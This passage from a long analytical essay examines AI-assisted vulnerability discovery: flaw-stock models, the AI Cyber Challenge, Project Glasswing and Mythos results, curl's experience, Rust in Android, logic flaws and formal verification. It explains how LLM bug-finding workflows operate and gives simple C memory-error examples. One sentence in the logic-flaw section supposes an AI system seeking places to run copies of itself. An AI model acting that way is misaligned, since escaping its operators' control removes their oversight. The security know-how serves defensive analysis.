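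The two sides' discoveries are probably not very independent. If 500 of the 1,000 flaws are easy and 500 are hard, and each side finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each still finds half of the total, as in the second row of the table. But the attacker then has only 90 flaws that the defender missed, 45 easy and 45 hard, instead of 250, because both sides have mostly found the same ones. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same AI model to overlap a good deal, which is good for defence.

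Attackers can work against this. Chauvin notes that they already concentrate on parts of programs that they know nobody has fuzzed. If the defender has found 500 flaws and the attacker finds 500 by looking only where the defender has not, the attacker keeps all 500. So if each side finds 50% of the flaws, the attacker's stock could be 90, 250 or 500.

In the model, the stock of 1,000 flaws is also fixed, but programmers add new ones all the time. Murphy and Stone point out that even security fixes can introduce flaws. Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year and its defenders find a tenth of the stock each year. The stock settles at 1,000, because a tenth of 1,000 equals the 100 flaws added. If AI lets the defenders find half of the stock each year, it settles at 200. No amount of searching brings it to zero while programmers keep adding flaws.

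Checking code before release keeps new flaws from reaching customers. If developers catch 90% of them, only ten a year get through and the stock settles at 20. In the long run, this is the most important part of Chauvin's forecast. But if AI also leads the company to ship ten times as much code, with the same flaws per line and the same checks, the stock returns to 200. Murphy and Stone cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones.

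### Signs of running low

If searchers have gone from finding a small share of software's flaws to finding a large share, different searchers should increasingly find the same ones. Two studies from 2017 give a baseline. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSL and Android, and estimated that someone else rediscovered 15–20% of them within a year.

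The two figures measure different things. The exploits in the RAND collection came from specialists, who had good reason to look where others did not, while people who report flaws to a browser's maker often use similar tools on the same code. These rates correspond to d in the overlap model. An attacker with a hundred flaws would still have about 94 after a year at RAND's rate, and 80 to 85 at the other rate. Both rates indicate sparse sampling, which fits the 6.9-year average life that the RAND study found for zero-days.

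By early 2026 the overlap in Linux had grown. In a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), a member of the kernel's security list wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Every day the list also received reports of the same bug from two different people, which had never happened before. He suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, in which case the kernel's developers might be working through a long backlog.

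One duplicate a day among five to ten reports would be a rate of 10–20%. Duplicates can rise without the supply of flaws running low, so this rate is only suggestive. If fifty people each find ten flaws out of 10,000, the next find has about a 5% chance of being a repeat, even though about 95% of the flaws are still undiscovered. People who use similar AI tools would also start finding the same flaws sooner than people who search in their own ways.

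Ecologists have a method for turning overlap into a total. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and see how many of a second catch carry the mark. Applied to flaws, with invented numbers, it goes like this. One team finds 300 flaws, a second team finds 480, and 120 are on both lists. The second team has found 120 of the first team's 300, which is 40%. If it has found 40% of everything, its 480 are 40% of the total, so the total is

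300 × 480 / 120 = 1,200.

Together the teams have found 660 different flaws, and about 540 remain.

Spring rejects this method for flaws found by fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the two catches are not independent. When both sides tend to find the same flaws, the method can greatly underestimate how many remain. In the earlier example with 500 easy and 500 hard flaws, each side finds 500 and they have 410 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 610. The two sides have found 590 different flaws between them, so they would conclude that only about 20 are left. In fact 410 are left, nearly all of them hard.

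Counts from Arizona State University suggest that the Linux kernel is not close to running out of flaws. WeLiveSecurity reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili described work with his undergraduate students in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. They compared their results with the 479 vulnerabilities that Mythos had reportedly found in the kernel. Using older GPT models, they found about 300. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos, built similar workflows around three GPT models, and found about 600. After training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000 and were finding flaws faster than they could write reports.

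A tripling from better use of older models is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos had found nearly all the kernel's flaws. If 479 were 70–80% of the total, the total would be about 600 to 680. But Chauvin's guess concerns only severe flaws, across all the code that Mythos reviewed, and the thousand may include many minor ones. The counts would be inconsistent with his guess only if a large share of the students' finds were both severe and new.

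The overlap is again unknown. If Mythos and the students found 400 of the same flaws, the ecologists' formula would give a total of about 1,200, and the students' thousand would be most of them. If they had only 100 in common, the formula would give about 4,800. Both totals would be too low if the two searches tended to find the same easy flaws.

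## What automated bug finders have found

The Arizona students got older models to find more flaws by improving the workflow around them. Such a workflow is an ordinary program that gives a language model code to read and tools to run, then determines what to ask it next. Most workflows go through similar steps.

### How a language model looks for a flaw

Suppose somebody points a workflow at the source code of Fenwick's login service. It first maps which functions exist, which of them call which others, and where data from strangers comes in, such as the login page. It then chooses suspect parts. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the systems of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated bug finders. Most finalists combined the model's reading of the code with older analysis tools or lists of functions that programmers often misuse.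 A function that copies a stranger's text into a fixed-size space would be on any such list.

Next, the model reads the suspect function and hypothesizes a fault, here that nothing checks whether the name fits into 64 characters. Hypotheses are easy to produce and often wrong, so the model has to test them. It writes a short script to generate an input meant to trigger the fault, then runs the program on that input under a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it should not. If the program runs normally, the model checks which lines ran, changes the input and tries again. Some finalists split this into two steps, first finding an input that reaches the suspect line and then making that line fail.

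Once the fault appears, the workflow repeats the test, checks that it has not already reported the same fault, and has the model write a report, often with a proposed patch. A report without a working test does not show that the fault is real. Open-source maintainers, who look after freely published programs, used to get many bad reports of this kind from AI users. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says they now get good ones. It also says that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

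A fuzzer could find Fenwick's missing length check too, but it does worse when a program rejects most inputs early. If a program decompresses a file before reading it, almost any random change to the compressed file produces garbage, so the fuzzer never reaches the code that runs after decompression. A language model can read that code, build the faulty data and then compress it. Zhang and colleagues describe flaws of this kind that the finalists found and an ordinary fuzzer did not. Some were behind compression or text encodings, and others required a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is similar. Five million automated tests had missed it, according to Kearns (2026), in *Project Glasswing*, a software vendor's blog post that retells Anthropic's announcement.

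Fuzzers also miss faults that don't cause a crash. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a program with two conflicting settings. One required visitors to prove their identity with a certificate. The other was supposed to delay that check but switched it off, and for 21 years the program accepted both together without a warning. Claude found the fault by listing the settings of 25 projects and working out how they combine.

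The two methods work well together. When the model's inputs failed to trigger a fault, most finalists passed them to a fuzzer, because an input that comes close is a good starting point for random changes.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. For about 143 hours, the finalists' systems had to work without human help to find and repair flaws in well-known open-source programs written in C or Java. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

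The organisers had planted flaws in the programs. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not reproduce the answers from its training data. They also supplied the entry points through which a system could feed inputs to each program. For a new program, somebody has to build these before the search can begin. In two thirds of the scored challenges, the systems had to examine one recent change to the code rather than all of it, which gave them a strong hint about where to look.

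An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Teams could earn up to 7 more for correctly linking an input, a patch and an outside report about the same flaw, but lost points if the link was wrong. Slow answers earned less, down to half. The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%.

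The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the planted flaws, but official sources disagree about how many were planted. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, put the total at 70, which means the systems found 77%. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now corrects the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%.

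| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA's text also describes the 68%, incorrectly, as a share of the flaws the teams identified.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and twelve in Java programs. The maintainers of one C program had meanwhile found and fixed one of these flaws themselves. Carney lists eleven patches for the real flaws, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, twelve of them patched.

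DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a correct link, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. This figure is too high for a single system, since several teams often paid to find the same flaw, but it leaves out two years of engineers' salaries. It is still not much money for a government or a large criminal group.

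Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, largely because its system kept working until the end, while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Theori lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions, which put it in third place, 9 points behind second.

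They also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running an ordinary fuzzer on them up to three times, for up to six hours each time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of these, partly because one team found several of them after adding only language models to standard fuzzing.

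The 86% overstates what language models contributed, because fuzzing, an older technique, could reach more than half of the planted flaws. The fuzzer had an advantage, though, because the researchers ran it only on entry points they knew led to a flaw. The finalists, by contrast, had up to 55 entry points to search in a single program.

Flaws that nobody planted are better evidence than planted ones, because no organiser has made sure that a system can find them. In late 2024 Google announced that its AI bug finder, Big Sleep, had found a memory-safety flaw in the database engine SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and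 SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000.

According to the same article, nearly all of these systems read source code, but makers of medical devices usually ship only binary code, the form that the machine runs. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had to build an entirely new system for such devices, and its research director said that AI still has a hard time with binary code. An attacker looking for flaws in a closed product often has only its binary code to work from, though such products often contain open-source parts, whose source code is public.

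### Firefox and Project Glasswing

The largest numbers come from Anthropic and its partners. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox early in 2026. A few months later, Mozilla fixed the 271 that Mythos, a newer model, had found, about twelve times as many. Mythos is probably much better at finding vulnerabilities, but the two counts don't measure how much better, because they come from different releases of Firefox and a longer or better organised search would also have raised the second count.

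Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave about fifty organisations access to Mythos to search their own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the results of that scan up to 22 May. Its figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), except the last two in the first column, which come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

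| | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 6,202, as rated by Mythos |
| Assessed by people | – | 1,752 |
| Valid | – | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Valid and still high or critical | – | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Outside security firms did most of the assessing and found that Mythos was usually right that a flaw existed, but less often right about its severity. Of the 1,587 valid findings, 31% were less serious than Mythos had said. Among all assessed findings, 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 such flaws. This projection holds only if the assessed findings were typical of the rest. If the reviewers started with the most convincing ones, the true number is lower.

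The rows also aren't strictly sequential, because some maintainers asked to receive reports immediately, without a human check. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports, and the 530 include 175 that only the model had rated as serious.

By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of them had a high or critical rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, since the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners.

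Outsiders can check very little of the partners' total. The companies were reporting on their own code, much of it closed, to a firm that sells the tool they used. So the public evidence about AI bug-finding comes mostly from open-source software, even though most of the claimed flaws are probably elsewhere. One partner, the network company Cloudflare, did give a breakdown of its 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity.

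Anthropic's own scans are easier to check. Before releasing a report on a finding, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the report's text. Once the report is out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. This proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw matters.

### Seven months of results

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has kept an independent count since April. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public record contained 37,966 findings by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure".

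The 37,966 candidates are all the distinct crashes or hypotheses that Claude produced, counted before anyone had checked them (Anthropic, 2026). People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by October. The low number of fixes therefore mostly reflects how slowly people check, report and repair flaws. That number may also be out of date, since Garrity himself found 442 CVEs that he could credit to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the company's record.

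The dashboard marks an entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A duplicate still counts as a true positive because the bug is real, so the share of true positives could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% even though more than 1,650 findings turned out to be duplicates. Garrity also finds this combination odd, and he takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws first. The dashboard's definitions suggest instead that Anthropic had been counting many bugs more than once. The duplicates equal more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries it had made public.

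He knows of attackers using only two of the 442 CVEs. This is some evidence, though not strong, that most of these flaws were not very useful to criminals. Anthropic reports flaws privately first, so maintainers can often publish a patch before attackers learn of them, and the most worrying findings may still be unpublished.

### curl

Chauvin thinks nobody had searched most of the code Mythos reviewed, but curl is a useful test because it has had plenty of attention. It is a program and library for transferring data, about 185,000 lines long, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations.

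A third party ran Mythos on curl in the spring and found a single vulnerability, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, called the fuss about the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt for sure."

In October, curl's developers brought a release forward to fix 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. They rated one of them high, a rating they had last given in 2023. By mid-November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports they had received in the past few months. Mythos seems to have missed many flaws that many people with other tools have since found, though some of these flaws may be in code that the developers added after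 the spring.

In November curl also took part in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Claude had rated one medium and the other 44 low. The curl team judged them as follows.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner pointed to a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but to a vulnerability in only 11%. The 91% figure is close to the rate that Anthropic reports for its scans in general. The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

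The 11% is partly a result of the curl team's recent decision to be stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg says that AI tools now report problems triggered by sequences of commands and options that real users are unlikely to combine, and he considers most of these problems theoretical. But he also says that worthless AI reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, and that the difficulty since then has been "high volume, high quality". The curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July to recover.

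Anthropic's more serious findings seem more reliable. The company checked 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects, and found that 85 met its standard for reporting and only one was a false alarm, according to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*, a Russian news report. But Anthropic was checking its own work, whereas the people who judged the 45 reports on curl would be affected by their own decisions.

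### Whether Mythos was overhyped

Hardly anyone who works with these tools now denies that AI finds real flaws in large numbers. Even sceptics such as Garrity and Stenberg agree. They dispute that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, and the evidence mostly supports them. The Arizona students got good results on the Linux kernel with older GPT models, and people using a variety of tools found most of curl's flaws in 2026. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that Mythos was "very cool" but that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Theori sells a competing bug finder, which gives him a reason to play Mythos down, while Anthropic has a reason to promote it.

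Doubts that Mythos is uniquely capable give little reason to think networks are safe. Anthropic could limit the danger from a uniquely capable model for a while by restricting who uses it, but if a good workflow around an older model can do much of the same work, attackers may already have what they need.

curl also gives some reason to doubt Chauvin's guess that Mythos and earlier tools found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. The only curl flaw to receive a high rating in 2026 came to light months after the Mythos scan. One flaw in one project can't refute an estimate about all of them, and this one may not have existed in the spring. If it did, Mythos had looked through a fairly small program and missed the flaw that mattered most.

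## Memory-safe code and the logic flaws it leaves

Scanners like Anthropic's find flaws one at a time, and maintainers like curl's repair them the same way. Developers can also write programs in a memory-safe language, which almost entirely prevents some kinds of flaw. How much this helps depends on how many serious flaws are of those kinds and what an attacker can do with the rest.

### Two mistakes that C allows

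The mistake in Fenwick's login service fits into three lines of C:

```c
char name[64];
for (int i = 0; input[i] != '\0'; i++)
    name[i] = input[i];
```

The first line reserves space for 64 characters. The loop then copies the visitor's input one character at a time until the input ends, even if it is longer than 64 characters.

The programmer could make the same omission in Rust, a newer language for the same sort of work:

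```rust
let mut name = [0u8; 64];
for i in 0..input.len() {
    name[i] = input[i];
}
```

Here the program checks each position before writing to it, and stops with an error when the loop reaches the 65th character. Java and Python make the same bounds check. A stranger can still interrupt the login service by sending a long name, but the mistake no longer lets them overwrite the program's memory.

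Another common mistake is to use memory after giving it back:

```c
free(session);
printf("%s", session->user);
```

A program might release the memory that held a visitor's session record and then read the visitor's name from it anyway. By then the program may have put somebody else's data there, and it would treat that data as the session record. Java and Python prevent this with a garbage collector, which frees memory only once nothing refers to it. The collector causes short delays, and Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that a phone's modem cannot tolerate them.

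Rust avoids the delays by checking the source code before the program ever runs. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the value, but the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects any borrowing that could outlast the owner. It also allows either several readers or one writer at a time. The Rust version of the mistake therefore never becomes a program:

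```rust
drop(session);
println!("{}", session.user);
```

The first line transfers ownership of the session so that Rust can free it, and the compiler rejects the second line because `session` no longer owns anything.

Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, need memory accesses that the compiler cannot check. Programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for their safety. Mistakes in those blocks can cause the same memory errors as in C, but the marking shows reviewers where to look.

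### What happened at Android

The longest record of how memory-safe languages affect security in practice comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, whose developers began moving new code to them around 2019. The table's figures for memory-safety flaws come from Google (2024) and The Hacker News (2025), and the last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
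| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| Share of all Android flaws | 76% | 24% |
| All flaws | About 293 | About 150 |
| Flaws of other kinds | About 70 | About 114 |

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android vulnerabilities in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell by more than four fifths, so their share did not shrink simply because other flaws had multiplied.

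Flaws of other kinds rose by about 60%, but Android was growing too. Google's simulation of the change, which uses numbers similar to Android's, assumes that the code doubles every six years, which means it grows by 78% in five. If Android grew that fast, its other flaws grew no faster than its code. Rust seems to have removed the kinds of flaw it was meant to remove and done little about the rest.

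Vander Stoep also compares the languages by memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of code. Google had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. He calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold, though the two figures give about five thousandfold.

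A rate based on a single flaw is unreliable, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the Rust code contained fifty such flaws, the rate would be ten per million lines, still a hundred times lower than for C and C++. The `unsafe` blocks don't change this conclusion. They make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, and at the C and C++ rate they alone would contain about 200 flaws, compared with the one found in all the Rust code.

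The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for decoding images, and Google fixed it before any public release. It would have been hard to exploit anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible areas, and a program crashes if it tries to read or write there.

*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for fifteen proposed defences and rates only the evidence for memory-safe languages "strong". That rating rests mainly on the same Android series, which Google compiled about its own product. I still trust the direction of the effect, because the effect is large and the mechanism is well understood.

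### Leaving the old code alone

Google got these results without rewriting Android. Most of the code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, but it was getting older, and Google argues that most of the risk comes from new code. Google bases this on the exponential lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Android and Chromium, 13.5% remain after five years, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes in the open-source study, it has 3.4 times as many.

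This makes rewriting look like a poor use of money, since a company can stop adding memory-safety flaws and wait for people to find and fix the existing ones. But the measured lifetimes leave out flaws that AI may find and that fuzzers and human reviewers never would.

The records for 2026 suggest that many such flaws existed. Lbath and colleagues looked at software where the age of a flaw is known, and found that monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as high between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the rise in reports of flaws of all ages, so old code has turned out to be no worse than new code, though less clean than the decay curve implied. Google's figures also end before most of this surge. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one monthly Android update fixed more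 than 200 vulnerabilities. That is more than the table implies for all of 2024, although a monthly update may cover parts that Google's series leaves out.

Owners of old C and C++ code therefore have more reason to replace it than they had in 2024, but doing so is still expensive. Mozilla, which did much of the early work on Rust, says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. The problem is worse in modems. A Pixel phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of largely proprietary C and C++, and Google's own researchers have taken control of one over the internet. For the Pixel 10, Google replaced only the code that reads replies from DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, using about 371 kilobytes of Rust. That code is a tiny part of the modem, but it has to read data from untrusted sources.

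AI might make rewriting cheaper. Lbath and colleagues found that language models had translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. Those experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be able to translate larger programs. A rewrite removes memory-safety flaws but may introduce flaws of other kinds, and people have had less time to find the mistakes in new code.

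### When every memory access is correct

The table gives an example of six of those other kinds, all in Fenwick's product. Rewriting it in Rust would prevent none of them.

| Kind of flaw | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization check | Any employee can change the director's password | A single routine that checks permission for every request |
| Authentication bypass | If the password server does not answer, the login page lets the visitor in | Refusing entry unless the password server confirms it |
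| Injection | The search page pastes a visitor's words into a database command, and the database obeys them | Sending the command and the visitor's words separately |
| Race condition | The server checks where a shortcut leads, and the user redirects it before the server opens it | Checking and opening in one indivisible step |
| Flawed protocol design | Someone between the user and the server can make both fall back to an old, weak form of encryption | A design in which both sides can detect the interference |
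| Unsafe default | Every new folder is open to the public until its owner closes it | Starting with folders closed |

Rust's ownership rules prevent two parts of a program from changing the same memory at once without coordination. The race condition in the table involves a shortcut on a disk, which those rules do not cover.

These flaws were somewhat harder for automated tools to find because they rarely make a program crash. A tool that looks for them has to work out what the program ought to forbid. PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers, describes how the software company WorkOS gets language models to do this. The model identifies things that should stay connected, such as a person, an account and an action, and then looks for a path through the code where the connection is lost. On Fenwick's password page, nothing connects the person who logged in to the account whose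 password changes.

GitHub reports in *How to scan for vulnerabilities* that its AI tool is very effective at finding authentication bypasses and missing authorization checks. GitHub is describing its own product, but others have had similar results in software that experts had already searched hard. Fangang Bu and Huiming Liu of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab built an automated pipeline that found more than 100 logic flaws in Chrome and Android, according to a conference preview by the security company Straiker. The preview came out before their talk and was plainly meant to attract an audience, and a count alone doesn't show how severe the flaws are. Still, the number is notable because the makers of Chrome and Android are among those that have done the most about memory safety, and the search found many flaws of other kinds.

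In *rust-in-peace* (August 2026), Sergey Gordeychik reports the results of an AI-assisted search for flaws in Rust code. He confirmed 63 findings by triggering each one in the real software, sent maintainers 71 reports and saw 33 fixes or other resolutions. Two of the flaws were in Chromium's image-processing code and six were in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Many of the types he lists can only make a program stop or run very slowly. Others were logic flaws, and some came from numbers that were truncated before reaching `unsafe` code, where they could cause memory errors. He does not give the number of lines he searched, so his 63 findings cannot be compared with Android's 0.2 per million lines.

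Yan Shoshitaishvili, whose students searched the Linux kernel, told the Black Hat conference that the bugs had not disappeared in attempts to reimplement important C and C++ libraries in Rust (Forrester, 2026). Forrester doesn't say how many bugs there were or what types, so the remark could mean several things. A faithful translation of Fenwick's password page would reproduce the missing check, while a hasty translation might add new mistakes or use a lot of `unsafe` code. The remark would contradict the Android figures only if most of the surviving bugs were memory errors in ordinary Rust.

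### Less control or different control

An attacker who exploits a memory-safety flaw may be able to make the program run any code. A logic flaw usually makes the program perform one of its normal functions for someone who shouldn't have access to it. For example, someone who exploits the flaw in Fenwick's password page can read the director's files on thirty thousand servers but cannot run a program on any of them.

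Google reports that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe and versatile than other flaws, and easier to reach remotely. But the worst logic flaws give attackers just as much control. Shellshock was a logic flaw that let attackers run commands on web servers because Bash treated text that should have been plain data as a command. In 2021, the Log4Shell flaw let attackers run code on servers through Log4j, a logging library written in Java, which is a memory-safe language.

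Attackers can also exploit logic flaws more reliably than memory flaws, because randomizing the layout of memory doesn't stop an attack that doesn't depend on knowing memory addresses. The security firm Calif describes a flaw it published in July 2026 as a "pure-logic, 100% reliable" path from an ordinary Windows account to SYSTEM, the most powerful account. Zhipeng Huo of Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab made a similar claim about a 2020 flaw in the part of Apple's operating systems that starts other programs. He says an attacker could use it even from the most restricted app. NCC Group mentions a chain of logic flaws that gave full control of a Samsung phone through its voice assistant, Bixby.

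The Windows and Apple flaws help only an attacker who is already running code on the machine, and the Samsung attack seems to need a click from the user, judging by the words "One Click" in the talk's title. None of the three would get an intruder into a distant server unaided. So if memory-safety flaws vanished, attackers would probably find fewer ways to run their own code remotely, but those who found one could still take over the whole machine. The change would hinder thieves less than an AI system that needed somewhere to run copies of itself, because thieves often need only to read files.

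### Proofs about programs

Formal verification, which Buterin puts his hopes in, can in principle also deal with logic flaws, because the specification can include anything the program must do and the proof covers every possible input. For Fenwick's login code, the specification might be that the program never writes outside the 64 places in `name`. The proof would fail on the three lines of C above but succeed once the programmer added a length check.

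The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent on reusable tools. At the same rate, curl's 185,000 lines would take more than 400 person-years. Cryptographic routines are better suited to such proofs because they are short and mathematics already defines the right answer. Firefox and Chrome both use some verified routines.

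A proof holds only if its assumptions do. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. A proof that a routine gives the right answer may not cover how long it takes, which can reveal a secret. A proof also covers only the verified code. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of verified distributed systems in which most failures occurred where the systems interacted with unverified software.

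Spring's objection about unwritten rules also still holds. If nobody specifies that only the owner of an account may change its password, Fenwick could prove its whole product correct and still ship the flaw.

AI should make the proof itself easier to produce, and a language model's bad proofs do no harm because the checker rejects them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had proved the absence of crashes for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Lbath and colleagues rate this evidence "weak", since it comes from a vendor and the proofs cover only inputs up to a limited size. A proof for names of up to 1,000 characters does not cover a name of 1,001. "Does not crash" is also the easiest kind of specification, because it is the same for every program. In a 2025 benchmark, language models were weak at producing the code, the specification and the proof together, which is closer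 to what Buterin's plan would need.

### Abolish the class, or move to the next one

David Weston, who leads work on AI agent security at Microsoft, said in his Black Hat keynote that defenders would lose in "hand-to-hand combat" with attackers, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026). He wants defenders to remove whole classes of flaw with memory-safe languages instead of responding to attackers flaw by flaw. Forrester reports that he also recommended formal verification.

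Design changes have already prevented some kinds of logic flaw. Google says that safe coding tools have eliminated cross-site scripting, a form of injection in which a web page runs code that an attacker inserted, though the claim can apply only where developers use those tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering the templates from which a privileged part of the browser builds its objects. Mozilla froze the templates instead of repairing each escape. When it later examined the logs from its AI searches, it found many attempts to escape in the same way, which the frozen templates had stopped.

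Attackers may instead move to the flaws that memory-safe code doesn't prevent. Android still had about 114 of these in 2024, and AI now finds them far more easily than fuzzers could. AI may also be adding to them. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which programmers using AI submitted code three to four times faster while architectural design flaws rose by 153%. If both figures describe totals, the amount of code grew faster than the number of design flaws, so AI-written code need not have more of them per line, but there would still be about two and a half times as many to find.

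I think both readings are right about different flaws. Nobody wants a program to write past the end of an array, so the designers of a language can forbid it for everyone. The same goes for running a stranger's search terms as a database command. But whether an assistant may change the director's password depends on the company, so a language's designers can't build in the answer. Flaws that break universal rules can therefore disappear as a class, while flaws that break one product's own rules will last as long as people forget to state or enforce those rules. AI tools can help both attackers and defenders notice these omissions.

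We can still only guess how far this would slow an attacker with such tools. Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of the fifteen defences against an AI attacker, and the Android series mostly records vulnerabilities that people and fuzzers found.

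## Hardware flaws that patches cannot fully close

The seL4 proof and every memory-safe language assume that the hardware works correctly. Suppose Fenwick rewrites its login service in Rust, fixes the password page and runs the result on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with other customers' virtual machines. A stranger who rents another virtual machine on the same physical computer may still be able to read Fenwick's passwords by exploiting a flaw in the processor or memory chips.

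### Secrets left in the cache

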